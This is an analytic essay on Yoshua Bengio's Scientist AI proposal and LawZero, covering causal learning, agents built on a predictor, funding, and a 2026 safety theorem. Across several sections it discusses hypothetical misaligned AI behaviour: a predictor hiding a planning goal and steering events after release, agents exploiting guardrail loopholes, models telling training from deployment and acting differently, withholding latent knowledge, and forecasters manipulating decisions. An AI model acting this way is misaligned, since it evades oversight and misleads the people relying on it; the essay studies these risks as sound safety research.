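Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, half of whom take a food supplement. Of those who take it, 400 are healthy, compared with 200 of those who don't. The supplement may improve health. But perhaps healthy people are more inclined to take it, or having money leads people both to buy supplements and to live more healthily. All three theories can fit the survey exactly, but they don't all predict the same result if a coin toss decided who took the supplement.

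| Theory | Healthy in the survey (takers / others) | Healthy after a coin toss (takers / others) |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement improves health | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% |
| Health leads people to take it | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
| Money leads to both | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% |

Because the survey is equally likely under all three theories, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. Surveying a million more people would have an information gain of zero, whereas a large trial would settle whether the supplement works. With a prior of 0.5 on the first theory and the rest shared between the other two, the system would predict 700 healthy people if everyone took the supplement. That is the average of 800 and 600, and no single theory predicts it. The prediction reflects the uncertainty about the theories, but its accuracy depends on the priors.

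The main reply is that a system can learn from experiments without running them itself. Its training data would include reports of a great many experiments that people have already done. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, pressed Bengio on practical skills such as using a web page. Bengio answered that the system could train on records of what any agent did and what happened next.

This reply works well where people have run good experiments, and a system that has learned the causes involved can sometimes combine them to answer questions that nobody has tested. But recorded actions are not always experiments. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, their records can make a helpful drug look harmful, and the system needs information about why the doctors chose it. Logs from software agents are better because they can include every input an agent received before it acted,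 but they still cover only actions that some agent has tried.

Scientist AI also has to wait for someone to run each new experiment, which slows its learning. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers would currently have to retrain or fine-tune it to build in the results, though they could also include new information with a question. He hopes to borrow solutions from research on continual learning, which aims to let models keep learning while in use. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that a system cannot learn about causes without acting, but such a system will learn more slowly than an agent where experiments are quick and cheap, as Gwern argued. To speed up learning, Bengio proposes building an agent on top of Scientist AI to choose the experiments, with a guardrail to prevent harm.

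### From replacing agents to building them

After the paper came out, Bengio described Scientist AI in TIME as an "alternative to the current uncontrolled agency-driven trajectory". The paper had briefly suggested that "a Scientist AI turned into an agent" could be a starting point for safer general agents. By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, published in May 2026, an agent was the next step in his programme after the guardrail. He admitted that he could have communicated the idea better and that his talks had focused heavily on systems that don't act.

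The new agent would use the part of the system that assigns probabilities to statements, which Bengio now calls the *predictor*. For each possible action, software queries the predictor for the probability that the action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses an action that scores high. Critics had warned since 2012 that someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent this way. When Wiblin raised this, Bengio agreed that he was proposing basically the same thing, but he believes the agent can keep the predictor's safety properties.

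The biggest difficulty, left open in 2024, is that an agent might learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. Bengio now proposes that the network also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the probability is unreliable. He would also train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of question. Developers could then keep the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

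But if the agent and the guardrail share a network that has never generated the theory under which an action is disastrous, both will miss the danger, and the network may not register any uncertainty. Sharing a network also helps less with the guardrail that Bengio wants to build first, because that guardrail would supervise agents that other companies have trained. He told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail facing a completely adversarial agent is "hopeless", since there will always be some way around it. An ordinary commercial agent may not be that adversarial, but he thinks one trained by reinforcement learning could discover loopholes if it learned which of its past actions the guardrail had rejected.

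The change makes the proposal more competitive but gives up the simplest argument for it. Under the 2023 proposal, people could avoid the alignment problem by doing without powerful agents. Now someone has to specify what the agent should achieve and what counts as harm. Bengio does not think anyone can write a formula for harm, so he relies on the predictor to consider several interpretations of a rule stated in ordinary language and to give a less certain answer when they disagree. This helps when the rule is ambiguous, but not when a user clearly asks for something bad. In the interview, he said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely disaster than an accidental loss of control, and that preventing it would take international agreements.

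### A short-term and a long-term plan

Bengio and colleagues did not know how soon dangerous agents might arrive, so they proposed working on two plans at once. The short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing language model to write brief explanations of an action's possible consequences and estimate its risk. The model would also have to learn to turn text into statements that are true or false, because the probability that someone writes a sentence is different from the probability that it is true. This plan would take fairly few resources, but it would start from a model that had already learned to imitate people.

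The long-term plan is to train a new model from scratch to approximate the Bayesian probabilities, using examples from the world model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his mathematical guarantees apply only to this version. The guardrail that companies could adopt soonest would therefore lack the guarantees that distinguish his approach from theirs, although he expects it to be safer than current monitors.

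### LawZero's funding and experiments

The 2025 paper came from a team then called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, after developing it within Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. He is LawZero's scientific director and co-president with Sam Ramadori, its executive director, who came from the company BrainBox AI. According to LawZero, many of its researchers have ties to Mila, whose chief executive, Valérie Pisano, is on LawZero's board.

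Reports of LawZero's funding use different currencies, which makes them easy to confuse. LawZero raised US$30 million from its first donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a further grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. When Wiblin mentioned a total of about $100 million in April 2026, Bengio corrected him, saying that philanthropists had given about US$35 million.

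In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported the full amount as secured, but it is a maximum. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. It chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. That may be harder now that two governments could provide most of its money.

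Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He hopes that good early results will persuade companies or governments to pay for it. Introducing the interview, Wiblin noted critics' concern that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

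Bengio described two kinds of experiment that could provide those results. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and test whether deception falls as training continues, without a loss of ability. That second result could be difficult to show, because in LawZero's early tests a little fine-tuning on anything lowered most open models' benchmark scores. Bengio suspects that the original developers had tuned those models to the benchmarks, but fine-tuning can also make a model forget real skills. LawZero will have to distinguish these explanations before it can tell how much its own method reduces ability.

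As of late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no trained Scientist AI and no measurements of one. It did list an experiment on ordinary language models, by Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues. The researchers blanked out some of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at one sentence in a text, or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing labelled examples, they could also learn to tell the two disturbances apart.

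This matters for safety because developers sometimes blank out activations during training and add noise when a model is in use. A model that notices the difference might be able to tell whether it is in training and behave accordingly. That would be a reason to distrust tests of current models, including any that LawZero fine-tunes into a guardrail. But none of the models in the study were trained as a Scientist AI, so the results do not show whether that training makes a model more honest.

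## The 2026 argument that an honest predictor is unlikely to become dangerous

The 2025 plan left open whether a network trained only to predict could still end up with a goal hidden in its weights. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) gives a mathematical argument that this is unlikely. Its theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous network, but the limit depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

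### How a predictor could acquire a goal

One way a predictor could become dangerous is if developers score it on how its predictions turn out. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict his team's World Cup results and can do so by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system that can influence events has the same incentive to make them match its predictions.

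Training on a fixed set of past data removes this incentive, since nothing the system does can change the past. Some AI safety researchers doubt that this is enough. They argue that to predict well in difficult areas, a network must constantly choose what to attend to and what to calculate, and a general ability to plan may be the best way to make those choices. During training, a planner would answer accurately because it had no better option, so its training record would look just like an honest predictor's. After release, its answers would affect people, and it could start using them to steer events.

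The usual reply is that a hidden planner would have to develop gradually. A half-formed one would sometimes try to steer events during training, which would make its predictions less accurate, and training would weaken it by correcting those errors. A network could also behave well in training and differently afterwards in many ways, such as by crashing, and it is unclear why training would favour scheming over the others. These arguments make a hidden planner less plausible but don't show how improbable it is. The 2026 paper tries to turn the reply into a numerical bound.

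### From raw text to a guarded answer

The design starts with *contextualization*, which rewrites the training text to separate what people claimed from what is true. One of the paper's examples is a claim from the Flat Earth Society:

Before: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s².

After: In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s².

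The rewritten sentence is true whatever the shape of the Earth. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. The line is not always clear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but scientists inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Someone has to decide which conclusions qualify, and a mistake would teach the network a falsehood as fact.

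Developers then train the *Predictor* to give each statement its Bayesian probability, averaged over theories. If it learned only from records of what people said, it might learn only to predict what people say. So whenever someone claims X, "X is true" must be among the possible explanations for the claim. A companion network, the *Explainer*, proposes this explanation and other statements that might be relevant to the answer, such as "the author was paid to write this", and the Predictor gives each a probability.

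Suppose an advert describes a used car as free of faults. The Predictor gives that claim a probability of 0.6. It puts the chance of a breakdown within a year at 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Averaging over the two cases gives a breakdown probability of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.26. A language model asked to continue the advert would probably praise the car.

Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the main explanations for statements because one fact can account for many of them. If a compound is poisonous, that explains laboratory readings, doctors' reports and warnings in several languages. They present this as an assumption, and it is more doubtful in areas such as politics, where there may be few measurements to distinguish a fact from a widely shared belief.

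Ordinary software, called the *scaffold*, passes questions to the Predictor and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how much doing so would raise the risk of harm compared with withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor answers 55% but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

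The paper measures the increase in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p. This makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters, because a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%. The method assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong when someone needs urgent medical advice.

### Predicting consequences and selecting for them

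Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a model for the effects its answers have on the world. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and the guardrail depends on these forecasts.

Suppose two versions of the Predictor fit the training data equally well, but one gives slightly higher probabilities of bank failures, and its forecasts come true because they set off bank runs. If developers released both versions and kept the one with the better record, they would unintentionally select for bank runs. The rule lets developers add the outcomes to the data for a later model but forbids using them to choose between the two versions.

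The rule covers only a single training run. If customers keep buying the models with the best track records, they may select for the same behaviour over several generations of models. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists economic competition as one of four ways a model could come to influence outcomes without developers training it to. Another is that the model learns to search for whichever answer will score best, which is the hidden planner discussed earlier.

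Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping future outcomes that were equally probable beforehand, such as heads and tails, doesn't change how it adjusts the network. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A network with the goal of bringing the marker to +5 would forecast "right" below 5 and "left" above it. The mirror-image network would bring the marker to −5. A perfectly invariant Predictor has to treat the two sides alike, so it can't steer towards either +5 or −5. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

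Real networks make lopsided errors, so the paper requires only the training process to be invariant. If training starts without favouring either direction, it could still produce a network that steers to +5, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers to −5. The protection is therefore greatest when a harmful outcome has many equally probable counterparts that are harmless, but it is hard to say what those counterparts would be for an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on such symmetries, but they do not analyse how many there are.

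### The theorem

The theorem groups networks by their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian ones. Networks with about the same loss form a band. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

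R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most R_shell multiplied by C_bad.

If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the chance is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which is no help because every probability is at most 1.

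The proof takes a few lines. Suppose training leaves the network in one band with probability 0.3 and in another with probability 0.7. By definition, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over both bands can't exceed that limit either. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is only algebra once one accepts the limit on C_bad. The safety case therefore depends on their unproved claims that both terms are small.

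The definition of "dangerous" also limits what the theorem can show. It uses the probability of harm under the Bayesian posterior, because nobody knows the true probability. If the prior and the data lead the posterior to underestimate a risk, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can count as safe. The 2024 guardrail theorem aimed to bound the true risk, whereas the new theorem addresses the danger that the network departs from the posterior in a harmful way.

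The limit applies to the total risk over the whole period of use, unlike the threshold in Bengio's revised post, so it covers small risks that add up. But the guardrail still checks answers one at a time. Even with a perfect Predictor, developers would have to show that these checks keep the total risk below the limit, because the paper does not show this.

### Whether both terms are small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. For the harm to occur, the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one network in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction of networks that make all 10,000 errors is (10⁻²)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the numbers are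 only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

That caveat matters because neural networks generalise, so their errors often share a cause. A network that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could approve all 10,000 replies. If one in 100 networks within a band had learned this, and the mistake was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 0.01.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. In the simplest case, a network's errors point in a random direction in a high-dimensional space. With a million dimensions, the chance that at least half of the squared error lies along ten chosen dimensions is less than 10 to the power of minus 150,000. But according to the paper, harmful errors may not be this rare if they lie along directions in which networks with the same loss vary a lot. A shared misconception could have that effect.

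R_shell would also be very hard to measure. It is a fraction of networks with random weights, and these almost never predict well. To learn how many good predictors are dangerous, researchers would have to find random networks that happened to predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics might help.

C_bad matters just as much. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that predates the paper, Bengio (2025) used Go to show how rare successful plans are. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 of them, random play succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet AlphaGo learned to win because its training rewarded winning. In the theorem's terms, R_shell was tiny but C_bad was enormous. The rarity of harmful plans therefore protects people only if training does not push a predictor towards harm as it pushed AlphaGo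 towards winning.

Consequence-invariant training is a good reason to expect no such push, but one could still arise by accident. Because C_bad compares networks that predict equally well, training would have to reach planners more easily than other networks with the same loss. That could happen if one general planning ability is easier to learn than a large collection of separate rules, as the people worried about hidden planners suspect.

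Bengio and colleagues reply that a perfect Predictor would give the Bayesian answers whatever went on inside it, and that an imperfect one would need a pattern of errors that training never rewards to be dangerous. They also require training to include enough questions about safety for such errors to raise the loss. This is a good answer when a planner must deceive the guardrail thousands of times, but a weaker one when a few errors would do, because these might hardly affect the loss. For example, wrongly approving one recipe for a pathogen might be enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones.

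In April, before the paper came out, Bengio told Wiblin that his conditions gave "guarantees of vanishingly small probability that something bad will happen". The theorem supports that description only if C_bad × R_shell is vanishingly small. For readers who doubt that it is, the paper has a simpler result, which is that the system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges on the Bayesian answers and a perfect Predictor's guardrail would be adequate. This result doesn't solve the problem from 2023 of not knowing how far a real network is from the limit.

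### Predictions that change what they predict

The 2025 plan dealt with self-fulfilling predictions by having the predictor estimate the probability on the assumption that its answer would have no influence. Critics objected that this makes predictions less accurate, since people ask for them in order to act on them. The 2026 design accounts for the influence by looking for an answer that will still be right after people have seen it. If several answers qualify, as in the bank example, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as which one leads to the least harm.

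Sometimes no prediction stays accurate once people act on it. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it.

| Published prediction | Extra care | Actual risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 70 points |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 51 points |
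| 70% | No | 90% | 20 points |
| 20% | No | 90% | 70 points |

The prediction with the smallest error is 70%, which would leave the patients without extra care. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can choose the answer that comes closest to being consistent, which is also 70% here. The guardrail might not block this answer, because publishing it adds no risk if the hospital also gives no extra care when it receives no prediction. A rule that favoured safety could select 71% instead, but the scaffold would then publish a figure known to be less accurate.

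It would be better to ask for two probabilities, one with extra care and one without. Hudson shows that this creates a new problem if the forecaster's score depends on what happens next: the forecaster could exaggerate the risk with care so that the hospital withholds care, because an outcome with a 90% risk is easier to predict than one with a 20% risk. He proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each one's gain being the others' loss, so that none benefits from changing the hospital's decision. In a simple simulated environment, this removed manipulation that models had already learned. Bengio's training rule removes the incentive more directly, because a forecast's effects never count towards the score. Bengio's reply to the objection is therefore convincing about incentives, but the scaffold still needs a better rule for cases like the hospital's.

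### What a model's answers leave out

A network's internal calculations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. For example, a network might detect a subtle fault in a bridge but report the bridge as sound because a human inspector would. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Contextualization helps because users can ask whether the bridge is sound instead of what an inspector would write. The Explainer's statements also feed into the answer, so a false explanation should conflict with other probabilities and raise the loss. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that with enough data and computing power, a model might still withhold what it knows but would not be confidently wrong. A guardrail could then block any action whose safety was uncertain. Nobody can be sure whether a future harm will happen,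 so he would ask about its probability. For example, the question of whether the Bayesian probability of harm is below 1% has a definite answer.

The paper's proof that confident errors become rare relies on the strong assumption that the network approaches the Bayesian answers on nearly all the questions people will ask. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, and confident errors could remain on rare questions. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the Explainer could not reveal. They argue that the safety theorem does not need a full solution to this problem, since a hidden belief can do harm only through the network's answers. That is right, but the argument still depends on harmful patterns of answers being rare.

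An audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, and Bengio mentioned that statements might drift from their usual meaning. For example, "This action is safe" could come to mean "a reviewer would call this action safe". The two usually agree, so the difference might show up only when a reviewer had missed something. He proposed checking the Predictor's interpretations against those of an ordinary language model.

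### Who defines the harm

The theorem applies to a harm that the designers specify. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. The Predictor is not trained to avoid the harm, so its training does not reward it for finding loopholes in the definition.

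This is a good answer for a Predictor that only gives probabilities. But the theorem does not cover harms that the designers left out of their definition, and the guardrail will still allow them. An agent built on the Predictor would also search for actions that score well, which brings back the pressure to exploit that definition. The mathematics does not determine what counts as wrong, and Bengio said in the talk that this should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one.

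### Exclusions and tests

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, deliberate manipulation of the prior or the data, or interactions between several Predictors. It also excludes larger agents built on the Predictor, so the agents that Bengio now wants to build will need their own safety argument.

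There appears to be no substantial outside assessment of the theorem as of early December 2026, but earlier criticism is still relevant to its assumptions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which discusses the 2025 plan, argues that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The theorem addresses part of this concern, the goals that arise inside the Predictor, but does not cover what people build with the Predictor.

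Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same claim as a fact and as something a person said, to see whether it keeps the two apart. They could also check whether its answers change when they paraphrase or translate a question. To test for a large C_bad, they could check whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its adjustments, helps identify dangerous networks among those with the same loss. They could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.
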